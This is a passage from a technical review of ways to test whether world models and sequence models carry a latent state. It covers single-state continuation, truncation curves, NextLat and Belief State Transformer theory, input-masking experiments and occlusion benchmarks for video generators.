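These results make sense because a belief update both advances the estimate and corrects it when a measurement arrives. Forecasting without measurements tests only how well a method advances its estimate, while driving also depends on the corrections. A method that drifts quickly without measurements may also recover quickly when they return. Open-loop error is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model can advance a state, but a poor way to choose a model for a robot that receives measurements most of the time.

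The size of the difference depends on the controller. Raghavan and Singh repeated the comparison with a controller that followed a point moving along the path on a fixed schedule. The correlations were 0.85 with measurements and 0.80 without them, but choosing a method by the error without measurements led to the wrong choice in only 15 conditions, compared with 18 for the error with measurements.

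Training for longer periods without landmarks also had mixed effects. It reduced one method's tracking error from 1.72 to 1.06 metres when several sensing problems occurred together, but raised another method's error during a single long outage from 0.34 to 0.82 metres.

Better forecasts did not guarantee better control for the four-legged robot either. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released model on data from a new physics simulation, then used each copy to train a walking policy. All 18 copies predicted the new simulation better than the original model did, both one and eight steps ahead. But when Singh tested the policies in that simulation, 13 of the 18 failed to walk.

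## Continuing from a single state

During an open-loop forecast, a model can often still use stored information about earlier steps. Singh's models of the four-legged robot started from 32 steps of measurements, and a transformer normally keeps its whole key-value cache. In single-state continuation, the tester lets the model encode a sequence, keeps the last state, deletes all earlier states and observations, and has the model predict onward. Any information in the forecast about that particular sequence must then come from that one state.

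The World Machine tests include Prediction Shallow, a multi-step test in which the model can attend to the states it generates, and Prediction Local, a single-step test with attention off.

The long form tests whether one state is a sufficient summary of the sequence so far. The model computes every generated state from the stored one, so the generated states cannot add information about the sequence, and a good forecast shows that the stored state contained the information required. A bad forecast is harder to interpret, because the stored state may have lacked some of that information or errors in the update rule may have accumulated.

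The short form applies the update rule only once, so errors cannot build up. A good score shows that the rule works on a state alone. But predicting one step may take little information. If an object moves slowly, its next position is close to its last one, so a state that omits the velocity will still give a good prediction.

The first step of the long form is the same computation as the short form. Attention computes a weighted average of the value vectors of the available states, with weights that add up to 1. When only one state is available, its weight is 1, so the result is the same as with attention off. From the second step on, the model can also attend to the stored state, so the states it generates may omit information, such as the frequency of a wave. To check for this, a tester can keep attention off throughout the long run or delete all but the newest state partway through.

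A network with a small error after one step can still drift far over a long run. Kumar and Isola (2026), in *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence*, trained recurrent networks to reproduce a transformer's memory vectors one step at a time, then let the networks update their own memory while still receiving the true inputs. The error after one step only partly predicted how far the memory drifted over a long run. Extra training on the networks' own memory vectors seemed to increase the drift early in a run but made it level off much lower. A tester who measured only single-step error could therefore have chosen the network that drifted more in the long run.

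### The truncation curve

When the long form fails, a tester can look for the missing information by varying how many stored states the model keeps. The tester supplies the last state, then the last 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the full history, has the model forecast the same later steps each time, and plots the error against the number of states.

For simple processes, the curve can be calculated exactly. The table gives the mean squared error ten steps ahead for three imaginary models that predict as well as possible from the states they receive. The drifting quantity is the slow one from the discussion of reference scores, and the rotating point is the noiseless one from the opening example.

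| What each state contains | 1 state | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting quantity: running estimate from all readings | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Rotating point: latest observation only | 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drifting quantity: latest reading only | 0.365 | 0.298 | 0.234 | 0.188 | 0.167 | 0.163 |

A flat curve means that older states add no information beyond the newest one. The model passes only if its error is also low, because a model that ignores its states also has a flat curve, at the no-information floor (0.503 for the drifting quantity).

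A curve that falls and then levels off means that the model can continue as well from the last few states as from the whole history. For the rotating point, two states are enough, so the model still has a compact summary, but it is spread over two vectors. The data can also cause the levelling off, because no model gains from older states if what they describe no longer affects the process.

If the curve keeps falling, each older state contains information that the newer ones lack. The model in the last row stores single readings and averages them again for every forecast. Its curve flattens at about 32 states because older readings contain little information about the present value. If the hidden quantity never changed, the curve would keep falling as the tester added states.

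The last point on the plot has to be the full history. In the earlier example of a coloured flash followed by 20 grey frames, suppose only the state from the flash contains the colour. The error in recalling the colour is then flat from 1 to 16 states and drops at 32. A tester who stopped at 16 might conclude that the newest state was as good as the whole history.

A model may also do badly with few states because it never had so few in training. To check this, the tester can freeze the stored states and train a separate network to continue from the newest one. If that network forecasts well, the newest state contained the needed information and the original model could not use it. With a transformer, the tester must also specify what counts as one state, since a token has a key and a value at every layer as well as a final vector.

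### When a hidden vector is a belief state

In their work on Next-Latent Prediction, or NextLat, Teoh and colleagues at Microsoft Research prove when a single vector is enough. Let $h_t$ be the transformer's final-layer vector after the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$. For an ordinary transformer, whose vectors involve no randomness, the theorem has two conditions:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

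The vector $h_t$ is a belief state if two conditions hold at every step. First, $h_t$ gives the correct probabilities for the next token. Second, some function $f$ can compute the next vector from $h_t$ and the next token, without the earlier history.

The proof works by recursive decoding. Starting from $h_t$, the first condition gives the correct probabilities for $x_{t+1}$. For any choice of that token, $f$ gives the same vector that the transformer would have computed from the full history. That vector gives the correct probabilities for $x_{t+2}$, and so on to the end of the sequence. Multiplying the probabilities gives

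$$P(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:t}) = p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t)\; p(x_{t+2} \mid h_{t+1}) \cdots p(x_T \mid h_{T-1}).$$

Every vector on the right is computed from $h_t$ and the tokens chosen after it, so $h_t$ predicts the whole future as well as the history does. The formal proof is the same argument by induction, starting from the last token.

This recursive decoding is a single-state continuation, and the short form of the test checks the second condition. But the theorem requires both conditions to hold exactly, and it gives no limit on how fast a small error in $f$ will grow.

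### Why next-token training is not enough

Training on the next token alone targets only the first condition, so it does not guarantee a belief state. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues) gives a counterexample with only two sequences, ACA and BCB, which are equally likely. The second letter is always C, so a model can give A and B the same vector without losing any accuracy. After the C, it looks back at the first letter and predicts the last one correctly. But if a tester keeps only the vector for the first letter, the model can only guess the ending.

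NextLat's second condition rules this model out. The vectors after AC and BC must differ because they predict different endings. But no function can produce two different vectors from the same starting vector and the letter C.

Training a model to predict several future tokens separately does not guarantee that it learns the latent state either. Hu and colleagues use the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where D means that the next letter repeats and S means that it switches. After either D or S, each of the next two letters is equally likely to be A or B. A model can therefore predict each position as well as possible while giving D and S the same vector, which loses the information about whether the two letters match.

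The Belief State Transformer has one encoder for the beginning of a sequence and another for the end. From the two encoders' vectors, it learns to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end. If it does both perfectly for every pair of beginning and end, the vector for the beginning is a belief state. One can generate the missing tokens between them backwards from that vector, choosing the last token first and adding each new token to the front of the ending.

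Hu and colleagues tested this on graphs with several separate paths leading out from a centre. The model receives the list of connections and an end point, and must write the path to it. Ordinary transformers chose a path more or less at random, while the Belief State Transformer solved all three kinds of graph. Small networks trained on the Belief State Transformer's first hidden vector could recover every later token on the path. The corresponding vector in the ordinary transformer contained only part of this information.

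The original method is slow because it trains on every pair of a beginning and an ending. On a dataset of short stories, it ran about 15 times slower than an ordinary transformer. A version that shared one encoder and used 2 percent of the pairs was still about four times slower.

### The NextLat training loss

NextLat instead trains a small latent model alongside the transformer. This model is a three-layer network that takes the current vector and the next token and predicts the next vector, $\hat h_{t+1}$. It can repeat this for $d$ steps, using its own predicted vectors but the true tokens. At each position, the loss is

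$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t) + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[\lambda_h\, \text{SmoothL1}(h_{t+i}, \hat h_{t+i}) + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid h_{t+i}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+i})\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual next-token loss. The SmoothL1 term penalises the distance between the predicted vector and the transformer's own, behaving like a squared error for small differences and an absolute error for large ones. The last term compares the token probabilities that the two vectors give. The weights $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ balance the three terms.

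Training treats the true vector $h_{t+i}$ as a fixed target because the transformer could otherwise make the prediction easier by making its vectors more alike. The latent model's error still changes the earlier vector $h_t$, which trains the transformer to store in $h_t$ the information needed to predict the next vector. The theorem applies with a horizon of $d = 1$, and longer horizons only add training signal.

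The distance term accounts for most of the improvement. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with $d = 1$, a model trained with next-token prediction solved 33.1 percent of problems. Adding only the comparison of token probabilities raised this to 38.2 percent, adding only the distance term raised it to 50.7 percent, and adding both raised it to 54.8 percent.

### How far the latent model can run alone

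Teoh and colleagues used the latent model to speed up text generation. Their method is also a useful single-state test, because the latent model drafts several tokens from one transformer vector without access to the cache. The full transformer then checks the drafted tokens in parallel and keeps those before the first one it rejects.

The transformers had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. With $d = 2$, the transformer accepted an average of 4.59 drafted tokens per step on Wikipedia text, 4.86 on books, 3.94 on mathematics and 2.83 on code. These averages exclude the next token, which the transformer supplies itself. Training with $d = 1$ gave an average of 3.52 on Wikipedia. A model trained to predict four extra tokens directly averaged 3.04 on Wikipedia, but did better than NextLat on code, with 3.68.

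The latent model's predictions therefore remained useful past the two steps it had trained on. But the transformer's acceptance of a draft shows only that the two models' predictions agree, not that the draft matches the real text. A few words of context are often enough to guess the next few, so the comparison should also include a window model that drafts from the most recent tokens. The averages also don't measure the longest possible run, because Teoh and colleagues tried drafts of 2 to 10 tokens and reported the length that gave the greatest speedup.

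Their training records also show why a tester should score the decoded predictions rather than the distance between vectors. Late in training, the distance error rose while the transformer accepted a growing share of the drafts. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the scale or arrangement of the vectors may have changed without making the predictions worse.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the model carries a state forward. Each token rearranges five objects, and the model has to give the resulting order. Only even permutations occur, so there are 60 possible orders. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer and its latent model on sequences of 12 tokens, then tested them on sequences of 36. The latent model received the transformer's vector for the first token, then ran without the transformer. It was more than 95 percent accurate. The transformer failed beyond the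 training length because its depth limits it on this task.

This experiment removes the earlier history, but the latent model still received each new permutation as input. The test is strong nonetheless, because if the permutations are uniformly random, a model that remembers only the last few can do no better than guess among the 60 orders.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the latent model in these experiments ran without error and generalised to all lengths. The published result is narrower. If accuracy at step 36 were exactly 95 percent and the model never recovered from a mistake, it would make about one mistake every 700 steps and be right only 23 percent of the time after 1,000 steps. A tester could check the broader claim by trying all 3,600 combinations of an order and a permutation. The updated vectors would also have to stay close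 to the ones the model normally uses for each order, so that small errors did not build up.

Kumar and Isola found a similar pattern when the task was to track the contents of a stack. Their transformer did better at the training lengths, but the recurrent network that had learned from it did much better on longer sequences.

### Is one vector a fair limit?

A transformer stores a separate vector for every token, so keeping only one can seem arbitrary. A model that needs its last 16 states may track the process as accurately as one that needs a single state. If such a model fails the single-state test, the information is spread across several states rather than missing.

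The argument for the limit is that it reduces computation, the reason Nascimento and colleagues gave for Prediction Shallow. After 100,000 tokens, full attention compares each new token with 100,000 stored keys in every layer that uses it, while a recurrent network's work per token stays the same, as Kumar and Isola point out.

This argument requires a summary of fixed size, which can contain more than one vector. Teoh and colleagues note that their theorem also holds if the state is a window of the last $w$ hidden vectors, where the latent model predicts only the newest vector and copies the rest. If a model met both conditions, its truncation curve would be flat from $w$ states onward, and a tester could count that as a pass. The window's size must stay fixed, because a latent model that could attend to the entire history would not need to compress it.

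The right summary size depends on the task. On short stories, Kumar and Isola's recurrent networks predicted better with larger memories, although more training allowed a smaller memory to reach the same accuracy. Some tasks allow little compression. A vector of 128 sixteen-bit numbers holds at most 2,048 bits, enough for about 435 random letters. No model can reproduce a longer random string from that vector, so failing to do so is not evidence about whether the model tracks a state.

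Some models combine a recurrent state with a full cache. In Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer, the top-layer vector from one token becomes part of the input for the next, but the model can still read every earlier state. Keeping only the top-layer vector would test whether it completely summarizes the earlier tokens, though the design doesn't require it to.

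## Masking part of the input

A masking test removes some of the observations, and the model has to keep predicting through the gaps. Single-state continuation removes everything except one state. What a masking test measures depends on what the model receives in place of the missing observations and how long the gaps are.

### What to put in the gap

The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is often a possible reading. With a turn of 0.4 radians, the rotating point can produce the readings 0.992, 0.864, 0.600 and 0.241. Suppose the tester replaces 0.600 with 0 and asks for the next reading. The two-reading formula $2\cos\theta\,y_t - y_{t-1}$ gives −0.864, because the 0 enters it like any other reading. Repeating the last value, 0.864, gives 0.728. A model that receives a flag marking the reading as absent can use the two before it instead:

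$$y_{t+1} = (4\cos^2\theta - 1)\,y_{t-1} - 2\cos\theta\,y_{t-2}.$$

This gives the correct answer, 0.241.

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) predicts lane changes on a motorway from a car's own motion and its distance to neighbouring cars. Its data record an empty place beside the car as a distance of 250 metres and a speed difference of zero. Filling lost readings with these values would be the same mistake, because the model couldn't tell a failed sensor from an empty lane.

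They compared this default with other ways of handling missing readings. One of their models, a Gaussian mixture, describes how likely each set of readings is under each intention. It can leave out a missing reading and use the probability of the remaining readings, which worked better than any replacement value. For their other model, built from decision trees, repeating the last reading worked best at every masking rate.

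Repeating the last reading when a sensor drops out is sensible in a car but undesirable in a test of latent state, because even a model with no memory keeps receiving the old reading. Replacing the reading with a flag that only marks it as missing avoids this. World Machine uses such a flag, and the robot policies in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* give zero attention to a missing camera's tokens. Changing a masked camera's pixels did not change those robots' actions, and the same test is an easy way to check any masking code.

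The flag can also leak information. If a camera fails whenever the robot's arm blocks it, the flag reveals where the arm is. The tester should therefore choose the missing steps independently of the process.

### Scattered masking and long gaps

In scattered masking, the tester hides each observation independently with probability $\rho$. A gap lasts exactly $k$ steps if $k-1$ more missing observations follow the first and the next one is visible:

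$$P(\text{gap} = k) = (1-\rho)\,\rho^{\,k-1}, \qquad \text{mean gap} = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

Kılınç and colleagues used a two-state chain to get longer gaps at the same masking rate $\rho$. For gaps that last $b$ steps on average, a missing observation stays missing with probability $1 - 1/b$, and a visible one goes missing with probability $\rho/((1-\rho)b)$. The last row of the table uses their average gap of 25 frames, or one second.

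| Share of observations hidden | Mean gap | 1 or 2 steps | 5 or more | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, scattered | 1.1 | 99% | 0.01% | almost none |
| 30%, scattered | 1.4 | 91% | 0.8% | 0.002% |
| 50%, scattered | 2 | 75% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 70%, scattered | 3.3 | 51% | 24% | 4% |
| 90%, scattered | 10 | 19% | 66% | 39% |
| 50%, in bursts | 25 | 8% | 85% | 69% |

The same percentages describe how many steps before a randomly chosen hidden step the last reading arrived. With 50 percent scattered masking, the last reading arrived one or two steps earlier for three quarters of hidden steps.

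A window model can fill in such gaps. For the noiseless rotating point, any two readings in a window of eight are enough to do this. Only 3.5 percent of windows contain fewer than two readings when 50 percent of the input is masked at scattered steps, but 81 percent do when 90 percent is masked. In World Machine sequences of 200 steps with half the input masked, the longest gap is typically about seven steps, whereas the multi-step prediction tests remove all observations for 100 steps.

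*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how a trained transformer handles missing numbers in a sequence. In the simplest task, each number is the sum of the two before it, modulo 127. If the sequence starts 1, 2, 3 and the next two numbers are missing, the number after them is 13. A model can fill in 5 and 8 and add them, or it can calculate 13 directly as 3 × 3 + 2 × 2. If $a$ is the last visible number and $b$ the one before it, the direct formula is $2a + b$ after one missing number, $3a + 2b$ after two and $5a + 3b$ after three.

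To find out which formula the transformer used, Chen and colleagues gave it random numbers that followed no rule and fitted weighted sums to its outputs. For three masking patterns, the fitted formulas matched 90.0 to 98.8 percent of the outputs, and all three differed from the basic rule. The transformer apparently computed the answer directly from the visible numbers. Longer gaps made the task harder to learn, but adding layers or making them wider helped. They suggest that a wider network has room for more formulas.

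A model that advances a state applies one rule once for each missing step, so it can still fill gaps longer than any in training, apart from accumulated error. A model that uses a separate direct formula for each gap length has no formula for these longer gaps, so testing on them can distinguish the two methods. In video, an object creates a long gap when it stays behind a screen.

Long gaps are a good test only if the hidden input matters. Kılınç and colleagues found similar results for scattered and bursty masking, probably because most of their experiments did not hide the car's own motion, the most informative input. Their mixture model became more accurate as they masked more readings of neighbouring cars, because it had performed poorly with so many inputs.

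### Atari with a flickering screen

Hausknecht and Stone (2015) provided a precedent for masking tests in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, where they blanked each frame of Atari games with probability 0.5. They trained a network that received the last ten frames together, and a recurrent network that received one frame at a time and learned from ten-step sequences.

In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the recurrent network averaged 12.1 and the window network −9.9. This gap is weaker evidence for a carried state than it appears, because ten frames include at least two visible ones 99 percent of the time. The window network almost always had enough information to work out the ball's speed, so it must have failed to learn how to use it.

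Across ten flickering games, Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic advantage for the recurrent network over one that stacks frames. The recurrent network did significantly better only on Pong and significantly worse on Beam Rider, where it scored 618 against the other network's 1,686. They concluded that recurrence is a workable alternative to stacking frames.

### Missing input can be unfamiliar input

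Hausknecht and Stone also trained both kinds of network on complete frames and tested them on blanked ones. Both networks lost much of their score, but the recurrent one lost less at every blanking rate.

A drop like this has two possible causes. The network may lack a state it could rely on during the gap, or it may have a good state but respond badly to a blank frame because it never received one in training. The score alone can't distinguish between these causes, and the same problem applies to World Machine's Base models.

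The robot experiments suggest how large the effect of unfamiliar input can be. The benchmark in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* turns cameras off partway through simulated kitchen tasks and leaves them off. It scores a policy only on scenes the policy completed with every camera working. Two copies of the policy GR00T N1.5 received the same amount of further training on the same data, but only one trained with missing cameras. Both used the same method to predict the missing views.

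When the wrist camera failed 30 percent of the way through, the copy with this practice completed 46 percent of its scenes, compared with 29 percent for the copy without it. When the external cameras failed instead, the figures were 50 and 32 percent. With all cameras working, the two copies performed about equally well.

The remedy is to train all the models being compared with masking, using the same replacement for missing input and the same range of gap lengths. If a tester can't retrain a model, they can measure the effect of unfamiliar input by hiding a redundant observation, such as one of two identical sensor readings. No information is lost, so any drop in accuracy comes from the unfamiliar input.

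### How masking changes what a model learns

Training with masking doesn't have to reduce performance. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), agents trained with randomly masked inputs learned more slowly at first on six simulated navigation and driving tasks, but finished with similar or slightly better scores. The models may still have learned different things despite their similar scores.

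Chen and colleagues found a difference in a task where a tag before each number specified one of two rules. One rule adds the last two numbers, and the other adds twice the last number to three times the one before it. After training, they replaced all the numbers with random ones, kept the tags, and hid none of the input while checking whether each prediction still followed the tagged rule from the two most recent numbers.

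All four models trained without masking followed the rules every time. Of the four models trained with 10 percent masking and gaps of one step, two also did so every time. The other two followed the rules in 64 and 80 percent of cases. All their errors were on the simple addition rule, which they followed 29 and 59 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that these two models also used older numbers. Older numbers are consistent with the recent ones in a proper sequence, so using them does no harm, but they are misleading in a random sequence.

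Four small models are too few to estimate how often this happens. But the result shows that a tester who adds masking to make a comparison fair may end up studying a different mechanism from the one ordinary training produces.

Masking input during training can create the ability that the tester is looking for. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, trained agents that received the true observation only with some probability at each step. At other steps, an agent received the output of its own internal network, computed from its previous input and action, with no flag indicating which kind of input it had received. Training rewarded the agent for doing the task and never directly for predicting the next observation.

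The agents could swing up and balance a pole on a cart with only 10 percent of the true observations, which means an average gap of nine to ten steps. With 5 percent, they managed it half the time. In a car-racing game, they could still drive with 70 percent of the frames missing.

Freeman and colleagues tested what the internal networks had learned by training new agents entirely inside the cart-pole world those networks simulated, then moving the agents to the real task. Transfer worked best with networks from runs where the original agent received about 3 to 5 percent of the observations. When the original agent received most of the observations, its network learned no useful dynamics, because the agent didn't need them to do the task.

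Even the useful networks were incomplete. In one simulated world, the pole balanced at a slant, and the car-racing networks tended to ignore forward motion unless a turn was in view. These errors mattered little because the next true observation corrected them. The cart-pole observations included the velocities, so the network had no hidden quantity to infer, and the task tested only whether it could advance a state.

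If a model trained with masking passes the test, its architecture can learn a latent state when the training requires one. Finding out whether ordinary training would also have produced that state requires testing a version trained without masking, even though masked input will be unfamiliar to that version.

### Blindfolded navigation

In *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed nearly every observation of the environment from the model's input. They used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the grey key". Their blindfolded transformer received the instruction, the initial layout and the actions so far, and had to predict the next action. A second transformer also received the current layout at every step.

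Yun and colleagues found the task too hard when the model received only the initial layout, so in half of the training cases they also supplied the layout just before the agent reached its goal. During evaluation, they supplied only the initial layout.

They then trained probes to read the current layout from the model's activations. The table gives results for a room with six by six free cells. The first row shows accuracy in percent, and the other rows show mean average precision, where 100 is perfect.

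| What the probe reads | Blindfolded model | Untrained network | Copy of the initial layout | Model given every layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 99.5 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 97.8 |
| Object types, whole room | 64.4 | 24.4 | 82.2 | 56.6 |
| Object colours, whole room | 67.4 | 19.7 | 80.1 | 48.5 |
| Object types near the agent | 75.2 | 47.8 | 39.8 | 84.4 |
| Object colours near the agent | 75.1 | 31.8 | 23.2 | 83.4 |

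The position score is high, and the comparison with the untrained network shows that the probe did not compute the position by itself. But the transformer could attend to the initial layout and every past action, so it could recalculate the position from the beginning at each step. The experiment therefore shows that the model computes the agent's position, but doesn't show whether it carries that position forward from one step to the next.

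Copying the initial layout beats the probe over the whole room, because almost nothing except the agent moves. The scores near the agent are better evidence, because scoring well there requires both the layout and the agent's current position. Adding up the agent's moves on the initial layout would give an oracle ceiling for this room, but Yun and colleagues did not include one.

In this room, the blindfolded model's success rate was competitive with that of the model that received every layout, but it was lower in a harder game with four rooms and locked doors. In the harder game, the probe still recovered the agent's position with 99.0 percent accuracy, but its score for the colours of nearby objects was 47.1, compared with 71.9 for the model that received every layout.

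The 2026 robot benchmark shows that a policy can complete a task after losing sight without remembering what it saw. One condition removes all cameras partway through a task, leaving only the instruction and the robot's measurements of its own body. The copy of GR00T N1.5 trained with missing cameras, running without predicted images, still completed 33 percent of its scenes when the cameras were removed 60 percent of the way through. This policy computes its actions from the current input alone and has no memory of the images.

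The robot's position probably shows how far it has got through the task, and some tasks end with nearly the same movement every time. A version that also briefly extended the last images opened a stand mixer in all 34 scenes of that task, but failed in all 40 scenes where it had to move an object from the counter to the stove. In a masking test on a robot, the memoryless baseline therefore needs to receive every input that remains after masking, including the joint positions.

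## Hiding events from video models

Masking a sensor reading is easy because the tester supplies the input. A video generator usually receives only a starting image and a text prompt and generates every later frame itself, so the tester has to prompt it for a video in which an event is hidden. For example, the video shows water running into a glass, then the camera turns away or something blocks the view, and later the glass reappears. If the water kept running while the glass was out of view, the glass should be fuller.

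Many memory tests for video models use a still scene, which should look the same when the camera returns. A model can pass by storing its last picture of the scene and showing it again, which amounts to the persistence baseline. This strategy fails if running water raises the water level while the camera is away, because the stored picture still shows the old level.

*World Observer* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways a video model can fail: the object may stay in the picture when the camera turns away, vanish for good, come back exactly as it was, or come back in a plausible but wrong state. If the object never leaves the picture, the test has not taken place, so a tester has to rule this out first.

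### Checking that the event was hidden

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) introduces STEVO-Bench, a set of 225 tasks in six categories: continuous processes, motion, changing relations between objects, cause and effect, transformations such as melting, and the expected behaviour of people and animals. Each task has a starting image and two instructions. One starts the event, for example a finger tipping over the first domino, and the other hides it partway through. For general video models, the second instruction places cardboard or a curtain in front of the camera, or turns off the lights. For models that accept camera commands, it turns the camera away and back.

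Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can interpret video, judged the generated videos. It first checked that the object was completely hidden for a sustained period while the event was under way, and that the starting action had taken effect. It then judged whether the event had progressed while hidden, whether the physics was plausible, and whether the scene was otherwise consistent. A video counted as a success only if it passed all five checks. The table gives percentages.

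| Model | View hidden | Event started | Event progressed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 81.6 | 88.0 | 17.4 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 69.4 | 80.4 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 46.2 | 76.5 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 22.2 | 75.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Genie 3 (camera commands) | 84.7 | 78.6 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| HY-WorldPlay (camera commands) | 55.4 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-World (camera commands) | 35.6 | 67.8 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

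The success rates seem to count every task, including those where the model failed to hide the event. CogVideoX hid the event in about 50 tasks. With one video per task, one success among those 50 would give a rate of 2 percent, but the published rate is 0.5 percent. Counting only the videos that passed both initial checks would raise Veo 3's success rate from 8.7 percent to between 10.7 and 12.5 percent and leave Genie 3's at zero.

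Without such checks, a model can score well by keeping the camera still. *MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2026) compared ten models with 360 reference videos in which an object leaves the view and returns. One measure, from 0 to 1, was how reliably a detector found the object after its return. LTX-Video, which barely moved the camera, scored 0.330, while Stable Virtual Camera, which followed the requested path much more closely, scored 0.294. The best model, HY-WorldPlay, scored 0.582. The detector only needs to recognise the object, so even a perfect score would not show that the object had changed as it should.

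### The same events in full view

A model could score low on hidden events because it is bad at generating them even in plain view. Ma and colleagues therefore also had Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro generate the events with nothing blocking the view. Averaged over the two models, the event progressed in 84.6 percent of videos when it was in full view and 17.4 percent when it was hidden. The success rate fell from 46.2 to 12.4 percent.

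Most of the argument depends on this comparison. The models could usually produce the event when it was visible, so an inability to generate pouring water or a deflating mattress explains only a small part of the failures. Hiding the event does not explain every failure either, because more than half of the full-view videos also failed.

The figures for the hidden condition in this comparison don't match the two models' averages in the main results, which are 15.3 percent for progress and 8.4 percent for success. The comparison may have included only videos that passed the initial checks. The drop is far larger than this discrepancy.

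The cardboard could also cause some of the drop without any loss of state, because it makes the prompt more complicated and takes up part of a short clip. A useful control would show the cardboard for just as long without letting it cover the object.

Genie 3 and the other models with camera commands have no such comparison, so their scores near zero are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues noticed that these models tended to freeze the scene when the camera turned, and to ignore the camera command when the event did continue. In one video, the command was to turn right during a rocket launch, but the camera tilted up to follow the rocket. They suggest that the training data are partly responsible, because many training videos with complex camera movements show still scenes.

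VMem, a model with a dedicated memory for earlier views, reproduced the first frame quite accurately when the camera came back, but the event had not advanced.

### Scoring only what comes back

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WRBench and uses it to evaluate 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one example, a cat is supposed to jump from the floor onto a bed while the camera turns away and back. If the cat is still on the floor when the camera returns, the model stopped the event when the camera turned away.

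WRBench grades six dimensions separately:

- how closely the camera followed a requested path
- whether models that accept only text turned the camera in the intended direction
- whether the images stayed intact
- whether the event was correct while visible
- whether the target left the view and came back clearly enough to judge
- whether the returned target was in the right place and state

The last dimension applies only when the target came back in judgeable form, which happened in 2,073 videos, or 22 percent.

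Hailuo 2.3, which accepts only text, had one of the best scores for visible events, but only 6.3 percent of its videos showed the target returning in a way that could be judged. For Gen3C, which keeps a three-dimensional record of the scene, the figure was 73 percent. Yet their scores for the target's state after its return were almost the same, at 0.642 and 0.640. Each score is the average probability that a judging model gave to the correct answers to yes-or-no questions. A judge that could not tell would give 0.5, so 0.64 does not mean that 64 percent of the events ended correctly.

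Lu and colleagues conclude that when a target comes back into view, current models usually show it in the state it was in when it left. The state score alone can't establish this, because it doesn't distinguish a cat still on the floor from one that is now on a chair. Results by event type give mixed support. Changing an object in place, for example by folding it, lowered the state score after return by 0.068 on average, but moving the object raised it by 0.038.

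If models always froze the scene, they should have done badly on moved objects too. Some of the moves may have finished before the camera turned away, so the model only had to remember the result. WRBench checks that the target disappeared and returned, but unlike STEVO-Bench, it does not check that the event was still in progress when the target disappeared.

The results also cast doubt on whether larger models will solve the problem. When Wan-Fun 2.1, a video model with camera control, grew from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, its state score fell from 0.66 to 0.62. The share of judgeable returns also rose, from 13.8 to 18.2 percent, so the two scores come from different sets of videos, and the larger model's set may include harder cases. Each score is also based on fewer than a hundred videos. A second pair of models showed a smaller decline, from 0.664 to 0.649. This is reasonable evidence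 that size did not help in this family of models, but only weak evidence that it made the scores worse.

### Plausible is not the same as correct

Both benchmarks depend on automatic judges, and both teams compared the judges' ratings with people's. For WRBench, people compared pairs of videos on one dimension at a time. On the state of the returned target, the automatic score favoured the video that people had not preferred in 8 of 136 pairs.

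Three people labelled 180 videos for STEVO-Bench. The automatic judge agreed with them about whether the event had progressed 79.5 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 74.7 percent of the time. But progress is rare, so a judge that always answered "no" would also agree with people on most videos. Averaging accuracy on the "yes" videos and the "no" videos corrects for this. On that measure, guessing scores 0.5, the automatic judge 0.64 and the people 0.62.

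The exact success rates are therefore uncertain. But random judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap in success between hidden and fully visible events, because they would narrow it.

Choi and colleagues object that these judges mainly assess whether an outcome looks plausible. Human calibration can't fix this. For example, a pedestrian who walks at 1.5 metres per second and is out of view for two seconds should reappear three metres further on, but a video that puts them one metre further on may look fine to both a person and an automatic judge.

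Choi and colleagues measured position directly, using recorded panoramic videos and simulated traffic in which the true motion is known. Their program finds each object in the generated video, estimates its depth, and places it in three-dimensional space. It then compares the object's movement while it is unseen with its true movement. A separate score measures how often objects leave and return as they did in the original. The models generated each of the 200 test sequences in one piece, with every frame in context, so failures could not come from losing earlier frames.

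The recorded movement in this method is not the only correct one, because a real pedestrian might have stopped. The prompts reduce this problem by describing the intended motion, but they also give the model another source of information. The text prompts in STEVO-Bench and WRBench likewise specify the event. A model could therefore work out the final scene from the prompt without tracking the event while it was hidden.

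### Advancing the unseen part separately

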